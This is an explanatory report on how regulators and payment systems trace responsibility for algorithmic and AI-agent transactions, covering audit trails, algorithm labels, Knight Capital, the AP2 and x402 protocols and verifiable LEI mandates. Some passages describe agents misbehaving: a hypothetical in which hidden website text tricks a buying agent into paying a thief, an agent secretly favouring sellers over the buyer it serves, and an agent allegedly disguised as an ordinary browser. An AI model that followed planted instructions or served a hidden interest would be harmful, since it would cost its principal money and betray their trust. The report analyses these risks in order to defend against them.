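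For tracing, the proposal would mainly change who is responsible. Today 29 exchanges and associations jointly run the CAT. Under the proposal, each exchange and broker would report directly to the SEC or a contractor, and the SEC alone would answer for gaps in the data. Funding would also depend on Congress every year, so a budget cut could weaken the system even if every broker reported correctly.

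The proposal would also require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Two firms' clocks could both comply and still differ by 100 milliseconds if one ran fast and the other slow. A trading program can place and cancel many orders in that time, so the CAT would not always show which of two firms acted first.

Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same events. Names would remain with the brokers and futures with the CFTC. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In August 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (FTF News).

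## Trading rules that label the algorithm as well as the firm

The Consolidated Audit Trail does not show which program placed an order. Since April 2014, a 2013 German law on high-frequency trading has required traders to attach a code to every order placed by an algorithm. The EU and India later adopted similar rules. The SEC instead made brokers responsible for every order they let through to an exchange, whatever software produced it.

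### A label for the whole decision

Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, explained the reasons for labelling in *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide for its members. In the past, one human trader was directly responsible for an order and could explain it. With automated trading, several employees might each know only part of how a program worked, and firms did not like to reveal their strategies, even to regulators. Supervisors often could not reconstruct a program's decision because they had neither its code nor the data it had used.

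The label covers every decision a program makes without human help about what to trade, whether to buy or sell, the order's size, type, price limit and venue, and when to send it. For example, a program might quote prices for a foreign share using prices from the share's home market while that market is open and futures prices when it is closed. The guide treats this as two algorithms with separate labels because the program follows different instructions in each case. Switching to another supplier of the same data does not change the label.

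A label can be lost when an order passes through a second firm. In one of the guide's examples, firm B labels an order 123 and sends it through firm A. If A forwards the order unchanged, the exchange receives 123. But if A's software changes any of the seven features, A has to send only its own label, 456. An investigator would then have to ask A whose program had started the order.

### One order under the EU rules

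MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, replaced the German rules in January 2018. Firms must now include a code in their reports to regulators that identifies the person or algorithm behind a trade. The same code appears in their order records, as set out in *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

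Suppose a pension fund lets a bank choose its investments. One of the bank's programs decides to buy 10,000 shares in a carmaker, and another decides when and where to send the order. Simplified, these fields show who and what was behind it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm | Bank's LEI |
| Client | Pension fund's LEI |
| Investment decision within the firm | Algorithm 4471 |
| Execution decision within the firm | Algorithm 902 |

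On the trading system described in Deutsche Börse's *MiFID II MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, the number 22 next to each code means that the code belongs to an algorithm. If an employee had picked the shares, the third field would identify that employee.

The fourth field exists because a trader can abuse the market through the way they carry out an order, even if somebody else chose the shares. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) describes algorithms as possibly "responsible for market abuse", although a regulator can punish only people and firms.

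According to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a firm fills in the third field only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. If the pension fund's own AI agent had chosen the shares and told the bank to buy them, the bank would have named the fund as its client and left the field empty, so the report would not show that the fund had used an agent.

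### When changed code counts as a new algorithm

Under the German guide, a firm needed a new label if it changed a program's instructions and the program behaved differently as a result. Tidying up the code would not have required one, but a new pricing formula would have.

MiFID II left more room for disagreement because it requires firms to test each trading strategy but does not define where one strategy ends and another begins, as Linklaters notes in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. In February 2026, ESMA published non-binding guidance for national regulators because their practices had diverged, including on testing (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules, and must approve the change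 and record when they made it.

Eurex added this idea of a "substantial update" to its register of algorithms on 9 November 2026, as announced in its *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026). A firm that updates algorithm 4471 files the change under the existing code, states that it has tested the new version, and says whether it used its own test environment, the exchange's or a third party's. The code can therefore cover a series of versions, and the exchange knows when each one started. Eurex does not accept backdated or same-day changes. Starting in early 2027, it will ask firms for documents on their testing, but only once a year, so between requests it relies largely on what they report.

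### Little evidence that the labels catch anyone

Soon after labelling began, Karsten Hiestermann, who directed exchange supervision in the German state of Hesse, said that 90% to 95% of orders carried a label. His office's surveillance unit had bought new technology to analyse the data, which he said allowed staff to "ask questions". But Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* also quotes him as saying that "the quality of surveillance suffered". He may have meant that the labels caused problems, or that automated trading had made surveillance harder before labelling began.

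*Hochfrequenzhandel in Deutschland* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018) contains the German government's answers to questions from Green members of parliament. The government said that state exchange supervisors and the exchanges' own surveillance offices had the label data. But the labels did not separate high-frequency trading from other algorithmic trading, so the government could not use them to measure how common it was. The government had never evaluated the 2013 law, because MiFID II had replaced it.

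By then 121 firms had told BaFin, the federal financial regulator, that they used algorithmic trading. BaFin could demand descriptions of their strategies but had never needed to use this power. It had investigated algorithmic trades for market manipulation and reported suspected offences to prosecutors, but the government did not credit the labels with uncovering any of them.

No supervisor appears to have published a case in which an algorithm's label led to the culprit. Surveillance is confidential, so staff may use the labels every day without disclosing it. But after more than 12 years of labelling, the public argument for it still rests mainly on what supervisors could do with the data.

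### India makes the broker answer for the software

Many Indian retail investors want to trade through programs rented from software companies. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) does not regulate these companies, so its *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) makes brokers responsible for them.

An exchange must approve each algorithm and any change to it. It issues an identifier that every order from the algorithm must carry, and can use a "kill switch" to stop all orders with that identifier. The software company must get onto an exchange's list of approved providers. It acts as the broker's legal agent, and the broker alone must handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading. A customer whose rented program goes wrong can therefore turn to a regulated broker instead of pursuing a software company that may be hard to find.

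SEBI's rules are stricter for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce. The provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the program as a new algorithm. An AI agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box, so a provider that changed its agent's logic every week could have to register it every week.

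Investors who write their own trading programs need to register them only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second. Brokers must give each customer access through a unique key and a fixed internet address, so that they can trace orders to the investor and any software provider.

The rules were due to take effect on 1 August 2025, but the exchanges published the operating details only ten days earlier and were still revising them in late September. SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready start on 1 October and required the others to apply to register at least one algorithm by the end of October, complete their first registrations by the end of November and take part in a test session by 3 January 2026. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading from 5 January. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April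 2026.

By November 2026 the National Stock Exchange was warning that brokers and software providers must not get around the rules by passing off ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" ones who write their own algorithms, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports. Tech-savvy clients have to sign a statement that, among other things, gives up their right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. An ordinary investor misclassified this way could therefore lose much of the protection the rules were meant to provide.

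A broker that fails to get the signed statement may have to pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 in total. The penalty reaches this cap at 20 clients, so it may not deter a large broker. The exchanges do not seem to have published how many algorithms they have registered, which makes it hard to tell how well the system works.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade under the broker's identification. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls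 comply. The rule doesn't require brokers to identify which algorithm produced an order.

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, showed on 1 August 2012 what could happen without such controls. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the switch started Power Peg on that server.

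Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

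Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop its orders. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

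Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to NYU's *Defendant Name*, a database record of the case. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Knight had sent the orders and lacked the required controls, so the SEC did not have to decide whether to blame the technician, the program or whoever had moved the counter in 2005. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which Knight bore because the trades were its own.

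Labels might not have made the fault easier to find. Nobody at Knight knew that Power Peg was running. If the switch had also set the label, the faulty orders would have carried the new program's label.

The case has limits as a precedent. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year without preventing the disaster. The faulty program was also Knight's own, so the case did not test how well a broker controls its customers' software.

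### Which approach suits AI agents

An AI agent's behaviour can change when its deployer edits its instructions, when it stores new information, or when another company updates the language model behind it. Under ESMA's guidance, each of these could be a substantial update that requires a new test, but the deployer may not know that the model has changed. Eurex's ban on same-day changes would also be awkward for a deployer that updates its agent several times a day.

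Testing is also less conclusive when an agent can answer the same question differently each time. An agent that got one order in 10,000 badly wrong, at random, would have about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 orders without a mistake. In 20,000 real orders, it would make two such mistakes on average. A label would show which agent had made them, but anyone relying on the test would have been wrongly reassured.

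The market access rule avoids much of this problem because a spending limit works the same way whatever software places the order. A marketplace could enforce the manufacturer's €50,000 limit without knowing which copy of the agent had sent an order. But the limit has to cover the running total as well as each order. Ten orders for 4,000 valves would cost €48,000 each and together come to the same €480,000. Knight's losses built up this way, through millions of smaller orders. Neither limit would catch an order for 4,000 valves of the wrong size.

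A rule like this also needs a gatekeeper, and a direct sale between two companies has none. A marketplace or payment company that was held responsible for agents' mistakes would probably charge for the risk or turn away small customers.

India's combination of broker responsibility and algorithm identifiers looks more promising than labels alone where there is a gatekeeper. The broker is responsible to the customer, and the identifier lets the exchange stop one faulty program without stopping the rest. A marketplace could likewise block one of the manufacturer's 30 buying agents without blocking the other 29. For software that changes every week, Eurex's method of keeping one identifier and recording each update seems more practical than India's requirement to register a black-box algorithm again each time.

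## Agent payments by card and by stablecoin: whose authority is recorded

A self-employed plumber with no Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) can buy from a distributor that doesn't know him, because his bank knows who he is and the distributor trusts the card. Google, OpenAI and the card networks are now adapting card payments for agents. An agent can also pay with a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, such as one euro. Stablecoins can move between two programs without a bank on either side.

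Suppose the plumber wants his agent to buy 20 valves at €12 each, for a total of €240. He will be at work when the order goes through, so he sets the limits in advance.

### A card purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits for a future order, or closed, applying to one order.

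The plumber's agent drafts both open mandates. They allow it to buy 20 brass valves of a listed type from this distributor within the next hour, for no more than €250. His phone displays these limits using ordinary code, not a language model, and he approves them with a fingerprint. The phone then signs the mandates, which include his agent's public key. A program that stole the mandates could not use them without the agent's matching private key.

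The agent asks the distributor for 20 valves, and the distributor's software returns a signed checkout listing the items and price. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a hash of that checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different order. The plumber's wallet provider checks that €240 is within the limit and supplies a payment token, which stands in for his card number. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the distributor. The distributor checks the items and the quantity, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order before charging the card.

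| Signed record | Who signs | Who checks | What it can prove later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Plumber | Distributor | Which valves he agreed to buy, how many and from whom |
| Open payment mandate | Plumber | Wallet provider, payment processor, sometimes the card network | How much the agent could spend |
| Checkout | Distributor | Distributor, against its own copy | What the distributor offered, and at what price |
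| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Distributor | That the agent accepted this offer |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Wallet provider, payment processor, sometimes the card network | That the agent approved this payment for this offer |
| Checkout receipt | Distributor | Whoever settles a dispute | That the distributor accepted the order |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute | That the payment went through |

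If the agent had asked for 200 valves, the distributor would have had to reject the quantity and the wallet provider to refuse the €2,400. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in the material an agent reads, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check the mandates.

In a dispute, somebody still has to gather the records. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the card network may have the payment mandate but would have to get the checkout mandate from the distributor or the agent. The specification sets no period for keeping these records and provides no automatic way to request them.

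### Whose limits the mandates contain

The plumber may not be the one who signs. In the simpler of AP2's two arrangements, the company that provides the agent shows him the limits and signs with its own key. The distributor has only that company's word that he approved them. If a fault in the company's software showed him €250 but signed €2,500, the signature would still be valid. In the other arrangement, an outside issuer, such as his bank, gives him a credential of his own to sign with. The distributor has to trust the issuer but does not need to know every company that makes agents.

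The mandates also record only the buyer's limits. AP2 allows the seller to use an agent too, but it has no mandate for what a selling agent may offer. If a retailer's agent offered laptops worth €900 for €9, the signed checkout would be good evidence that the retailer had made the offer, but nothing in the protocol would show that the retailer had told its agent never to sell one for less than €700.

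A spending limit applies to one mandate, and normally to one purchase. For repeated purchases, the principal can add a budget, and whoever checks the mandate must keep a running total. This would stop one agent from splitting an order for 40,000 valves into ten small ones. But if a manufacturer gave each of its thirty buying agents a separate mandate with a €50,000 budget, the agents could together spend €1.5 million without any of them exceeding its budget.

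A simple programming error can also make a spending limit wrong. AP2 expresses a purchase limit as a whole number of cents, so one of its examples writes $200 as 20000. Another example writes the maximum as 100.50, which a program reading cents would treat as about one dollar. That mistake would block the purchase, but writing cents where a program expects dollars would let an agent spend a hundred times the intended limit.

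AP2 does not yet cover an agent that hands a purchase to another agent. If the plumber's agent handed the purchase to an agent that specializes in valves, the two agents would need some other way to pass on the plumber's limits.

### What Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI record

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies earlier, when an agent arrives at a shop's website. The agent includes proof of its identity in its request, so the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard has added a feature called Verifiable Intent to its system for purchases by agents, Agent Pay. According to Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software to merchants, the feature creates an unchangeable record of who was involved and what happened, which can prove that the customer gave permission.

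OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, requires a human to approve every purchase. Pogorelec (2026) describes the steps in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. A customer adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase and approves them with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that each approval creates a record of the purchase the customer authorised.

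This record is easier to interpret than an open mandate because it covers one order that a human has had a chance to read. If the plumber's agent had put 200 valves in the basket, the plumber could have seen the quantity and price before paying, though he might still have approved the order without looking.

So far, OpenAI offers the wallet only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its more expensive plan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time. Wagman supports more delegation because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". Once customers approve instructions instead of individual purchases, OpenAI will need something like AP2's open mandates to show what customers allowed.

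### The legal names come from the banks

None of these systems has to give the distributor the plumber's legal name. In one of AP2's examples, the seller receives the last four digits of the buyer's card, the card network and a credential number. The mandates identify the seller by a code, a display name and sometimes a website. They include a legal-name field only for payment initiation services, firms that start bank transfers on a customer's behalf.

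The agents have exchanged no legal names, but each side's bank has its customer's name from earlier checks. The plumber's bank had to verify his identity when he opened his account, and the distributor's bank had to check the company before processing its card payments. The payment token can be traced through the card network to the plumber's bank, and the merchant account can be traced to the distributor's bank.

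For a €240 purchase, neither side usually needs the other's legal name. If the valves never arrive, the plumber can ask his bank to reverse the payment, and the card network will settle the dispute between the two banks. Unlike an LEI, the card also protects the distributor, which normally gets its money even if the plumber fails to pay his card bill, because his bank takes that risk.

However, the bank's customer is not always the principal. If an employee lets an agent use a personal card to buy valves for an employer, the card identifies the employee rather than the employer. When a marketplace takes payments in its own name, the payment record may not identify the seller. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this second problem when the seller takes the payment itself, because OpenAI leaves the customer to deal directly with the seller.

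### Paying for the same valves with a stablecoin

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a protocol called x402 in May 2025. It uses the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had existed since the 1990s but was little used.

To buy the valves this way, the plumber's agent sends an order to the distributor's server. The server replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the blockchain address to pay. The agent signs a payment from its own address and sends the order again. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and accepts the order. Nobody has to open an account with the distributor, and the exchange can take a few seconds.

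The blockchain now has a permanent public record that one address sent another €240 worth of stablecoins. The signature proves that whoever controlled the paying address approved the transfer. The record does not show that the address belonged to the plumber, because any program can create an address for free without giving a name. It also does not show that he had set a €250 limit. If the distributor sends no valves, the plumber has no card issuer to reverse the payment and must get a refund from the distributor, perhaps by suing it.

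The plumber could combine the two systems. AP2 includes sample code for an agent that pays through x402 while its principal is away. The mandates would then record his limits, although the distributor would still have to trust whoever vouched for the key that signed them.

### Finding the owner of an address

An investigator can trace the stablecoins back from the agent's address, often to an exchange where somebody bought them. Exchanges must identify their customers, and in the EU they must also pass on details of the sender and recipient when they transfer tokens for a customer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet outside any exchange, the exchange must check whether the customer controls that wallet, but the plumber's €240 is below that threshold.

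Stablecoin issuers have similar duties towards customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with them. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, subjects licensed issuers to the anti-money-laundering rules for financial institutions. Many issuers can also freeze the tokens at an address, which could stop a thief from spending them.

These checks cover the points where money enters and leaves the system. If the plumber bought €240 of stablecoins on an exchange and sent them straight to his agent, the exchange would know his name. But if the tokens had passed through five private wallets first, the exchange could identify only the person who first bought them, who might have nothing to do with the valves. The distributor would need a court's or regulator's help to get that name.

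In decentralised finance, there may also be no company on the other side, because people trade with programs on a blockchain that sometimes have no operator. *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) reports the view of Chanté Eliaszadeh, a blockchain and AI lawyer, that US courts have reached opposite conclusions about who is responsible. One court found that nobody controlled programs that could not be changed. In the case of Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by holders of its tokens, a US regulator successfully argued that the platform was an unincorporated association, so people who voted on how to run it could be liable.

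### What an on-chain registry adds

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, gives agents a public register. An agent's owner receives a unique token that points to a file with the agent's name, services and contact details. A second register collects ratings from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of outside checks on its work.

This would help the distributor recognise the plumber's agent when it returned the next month and see how earlier sellers had rated it. But nobody has to verify the name in the file, so a stranger could register an agent under the plumber's business name. One person could register a thousand agents and have them give one another good ratings. And because the owner can sell the token, a previous owner may have earned the agent's good rating.

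The registration number is a pseudonymous identifier, like the customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail, but no broker knows the owner's name. The number leads only to another blockchain address unless the owner has chosen to link it to a verified identity.

### How much agents spend

The published figures do not measure either route well. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) repeats an estimate by Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure, that agents drove more than $22 billion of global online sales around Black Friday 2025. That figure probably includes many sales in which an AI tool recommended a product and a human paid. Jaupi cites an estimate by the investment firm DWF Ventures that automated and agentic activity makes up about 19% of blockchain activity. This estimate covers trading and moving money between investments, so it is a poor measure of purchases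 through x402.

*'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) cites a much larger McKinsey figure of up to $5 trillion of consumer spending, but that is a forecast for 2030. None of the three figures measures how much agents now pay sellers without a human approving each purchase.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

Suppose the plumber told his agent to get valves for a job on Mill Street, where the pipes are 28 mm wide. The agent wrote 22 mm valves into the open mandate, and the plumber approved it without noticing the mistake. The agent then bought 20 of them for €240, within every limit, and the distributor delivered what the agent had ordered. Wagman calls this kind of purchase "authorized, delivered, and wrong".

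The signed records would make the plumber's position worse, because he signed for 22 mm valves in a mandate his agent had written. A superseded version of AP2 included a non-binding dispute guide that separated wrong items the user had approved from those the user had not. If he had signed for 28 mm valves and the agent had bought 22 mm ones, the mandate would prove the error. To show that the agent had misunderstood him, he would need his original instruction, which is probably in the agent provider's logs.

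The older version also suggested that responsibility should usually fall on a real-world party, but could fall on the AI agent if it made a crucial wrong decision. An agent cannot pay, so somebody would still have to decide whether the user or the provider bears the loss.

The American Bazaar reports that Visa executive Forestell expects the company to keep asking whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He saw a possible difference in cases where both had done their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing the data it collects to prevent such cases. Better data could show where the misunderstanding arose, but Visa would still need a rule on who pays.

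In practice, the plumber would probably return the valves. ChatGPT Wallet leaves returns to the seller, and many sellers accept unused goods. The problem is more serious for non-refundable tickets or parts made to order.

### Companies put the loss in different places

Companies have begun to assign responsibility for agents' transactions in their own terms. The US retailer Target puts the loss on the customer who let the agent buy. American Express has promised to cover losses from eligible agent errors. Coinbase's AgentKit toolkit lets agents hold cryptocurrency and make payments, and its terms state that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase", as Jaupi reports.

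Target and Coinbase are protecting themselves from mistakes made by software that other people chose to use. American Express can be more generous because it usually both runs the network and issues the card, and it can decide which errors it covers. This coverage may also attract customers who would otherwise be afraid to let an agent pay.

Terms like these bind only the people who accept them. If a developer used AgentKit to build the plumber's agent, the terms might stop the developer from blaming Coinbase, but they would not stop a claim by the distributor, which never agreed to them. Eliaszadeh told Jaupi that liability usually follows control, so users are likely to bear the first loss. A company could still be liable for negligence if it released an agent without reasonable safeguards or ignored a known security risk.

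US consumer law leaves another gap. Regulation E protects people from unauthorised electronic payments out of their bank accounts, but the rules usually treat a payment as authorised if a fraudster tricked the customer into approving it. Eliaszadeh says nobody knows how the rules apply to a standing instruction such as "keep purchases under $2,000".

Suppose a website contains hidden text that tricks the plumber's agent into sending $1,900 to a thief. A court could compare this to the theft of his password and treat the payment as unauthorised, or it could decide that he authorised the payment by giving the agent access to his account. The amount is within his limit, so a court couldn't use the limit to choose between these views. According to Eliaszadeh, no US court or regulator had decided the question by August 2026.

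### Would the chip-card solution work?

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who bears such losses, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The model for this is the card industry's move to chip cards. At first, when a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy in a shop without a chip reader, the card's issuer normally bore the loss. The card networks then changed the rules so that the shop's side bore it, which gave shops a strong reason to buy chip readers.

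That rule was easy to apply because a bank could establish whether the card had a chip and whether the shop had used a reader. AP2's records could support similar rules for some agent errors. If an order exceeded a signed limit, the party that should have checked the limit would pay. If the provider's screen showed the plumber €250 but its software signed €2,500, the provider would pay.

The Mill Street valves are a harder case. The plumber could have read the mandate more carefully, the provider could have built an agent that asked about the pipe size, and the distributor could have asked what the valves were for. Working out which precaution would have cost least could easily cost more than €240. For small purchases, it would be cheaper to have a fixed rule, such as making the provider refund mistakes the customer had approved, up to a certain amount. The provider would charge for the risk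 and would have to guard against customers who blamed the agent when they had only changed their minds.

Wagman also wants mandates to record preferences, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits, but each must come with exact instructions for checking it. A program can check whether a ticket is refundable if the seller labels it properly, but "close to the beach" would be harder to check unless the user gave a distance. And because software must reject any limit it doesn't recognise, few sellers might accept a mandate that includes an unusual preference.

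Wagman doubts that private standards will allocate losses well, because every company in the negotiations wants somebody else to pay. The chip-card rule is partly a counterexample. The card networks imposed it themselves, and could do so because banks and shops had to follow their rules to accept cards. Visa and Mastercard could make similar demands of agent providers that want to use their payment tokens, but they have no such leverage over a provider whose agents pay with stablecoins.

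Even a good rule on mistakes would not cover an agent that favours the seller over the buyer it acts for. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that a provider paid by sellers would have a conflict of interest its customers could not see. The proposed remedy is a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients, with independent checks. The plumber would then have a claim if his agent had picked the distributor because the distributor paid for the recommendation.

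### Does an agent have to say that it is one?

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. The agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission and placed orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and of breaking US and California laws against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same rights as the customer and does not have to identify itself separately.

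In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction during the appeal. It heard arguments in June and had not ruled by 6 August, when Jaupi reported on the case.

Jaupi suggests that the case could help determine how courts distribute liability for agents. It may have only a limited effect on that question, because the dispute is over whether a shop can keep an agent out. A victory for Amazon would not settle who pays when an agent it has admitted buys the wrong thing, but it would let shops make agents identify themselves by admitting only those that do. Existing laws that require bots to disclose what they are, such as a California statute in force since 2019, are mainly meant to keep people from mistaking a program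 for a person.

OpenAI has its agents identify themselves. Pogorelec reports that the company asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots, and is working with several fraud-prevention companies so that their software does not reject its agents. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that sites must avoid blocking agents by accident. Some retailers block them deliberately, according to Steele. These bans give less scrupulous providers a reason to disguise their agents, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that poses as a human using a browser.

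### What "know your agent" schemes check

In September 2026 Ant International, the payments company behind Alipay+, announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a "know your agent" framework, which is meant to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. Gordon reports that the companies will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Zhuoqun Bian, who heads a sister company of Ant International, listed the questions a bank should ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

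Ayers adds that a scheme should record everything an agent does and continuously compare its behaviour with what its principal allowed. Ayers's company sells identity checks and would benefit from such requirements. But continuous monitoring addresses a weakness of one-time checks, since an agent can change after it passes.

The framework is at an early stage. Hasmord describes its technical details and timetable as vague, and says it is meant to connect the companies' existing systems, not replace them. Until the companies publish more, what "know your agent" means in practice will depend on what each network checks.

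Even a successful check may show the distributor only that an agent runs on OpenAI's service, without showing which of OpenAI's customers sent the signed request. When the plumber orders 20 valves by card, the distributor can rely on his bank, which knows him and pays for the order. The manufacturer's order for 40,000 valves would more likely be invoiced and paid weeks later. The distributor would then ship the goods with no bank backing the buyer, so it would need its own proof that the agent was acting for the manufacturer.

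## The verifiable LEI: proving which company an agent acts for

A distributor that receives a manufacturer's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) with an order can look up the company, but anyone could have copied the code. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is meant to fix this with signed credentials. The sender proves that it controls a secret key, and a chain of credentials links that key to a company and to a person authorized to act for it. GLEIF built the vLEI for human representatives and now proposes to extend it to agents.

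### From GLEIF down to one officer

GLEIF is at the top of every chain. It qualifies the organisations that issue vLEIs to companies. The manufacturer needs an LEI before it can apply for one. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, the issuer first gives the company a credential containing its LEI, then gives another to a person in an official role, such as the finance chief. Official titles come from an international list, so software in another country can recognise them.

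A company can also define its own roles. If the manufacturer has a buyer who may order parts but is not an officer, it can issue that buyer a credential for that role.

These credentials are not secret, so a fraudster could copy them all. But the distributor would ask the sender to sign a new message with the private key for the last credential in the chain, and the fraudster would not have that key.

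### How a stranger checks the chain

Keys get lost or stolen, so the distributor also has to know which key the finance chief currently uses. The vLEI handles this with a protocol called KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), in which everyone in the chain keeps a signed history of their keys.

The first entry in the finance chief's history contains her public key, which others use to check her signatures, and a hash of the public key she will use next. Her identifier is calculated from this entry, so nobody can substitute a different first key. When she changes keys, she adds an entry containing the next public key and a hash of the one after that, and signs the entry with the matching private key. Each new entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering visible. Servers called witnesses keep copies of the history and sign to confirm what they have received.

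A thief who stole her current key could sign in her name until she noticed, but he could not take over her identifier. Changing keys requires the next key, which she has never used and can store elsewhere.

GLEIF's slide deck *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) describes the vLEI as "post-quantum proof". The hash hides the next key from quantum computers, but with commonly used signature schemes, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could still work out the current private key from the public key.

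The credentials use the ACDC (Authentic Chained Data Containers) format, which WebOfTrust's *GLEIF* lists with KERI among the vLEI's building blocks. Each credential contains a hash of the credential that authorized its issuer to issue it. The finance chief's credential points to the company's, which points to the issuer's, which GLEIF signed. The distributor needs to know only GLEIF's identifier in advance.

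Each issuer also keeps a log of the credentials it has issued and revoked. If the finance chief leaves, the vLEI issuer revokes her role credential, and anyone who then checks the log can see that she no longer represents the company.

### A finance chief authorises a treasury agent

In its September 2026 working paper on agent payments, GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential at the bottom of this chain. A person with a role credential would issue it to an agent. It would list what the agent may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when. That person's key history would include the agent's identifier from the moment the identifier was created.

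GLEIF's main example is a finance chief who lets a treasury agent convert money between currencies. Suppose the valve manufacturer's American customers pay it in dollars, and it wants to convert the dollars it doesn't need into euros. On 1 March the finance chief authorises the agent to make these conversions through one payment provider, for up to $500,000 each, until 31 March.

On 12 March the agent finds $420,000 to spare. It signs an instruction to convert the money and sends it to the provider with the whole chain:

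| Credential | From | To | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified issuer | GLEIF | vLEI issuer | The issuer may issue vLEIs |
| Legal entity | vLEI issuer | Manufacturer | This is the company with that LEI |
| Official role | vLEI issuer | Finance chief | She is the company's finance chief |
| Agent mandate | Finance chief | Treasury agent | It may convert up to $500,000 at a time until 31 March |

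The provider checks each signature against the signer's key history and checks that nobody has revoked the credentials. It then compares the instruction with the mandate. The amount and date are within the limits, so the provider makes the conversion using its own access to the payment networks. The agent never holds the company's banking passwords, which many banks forbid customers to share. A signed record of the instruction remains for any later dispute.

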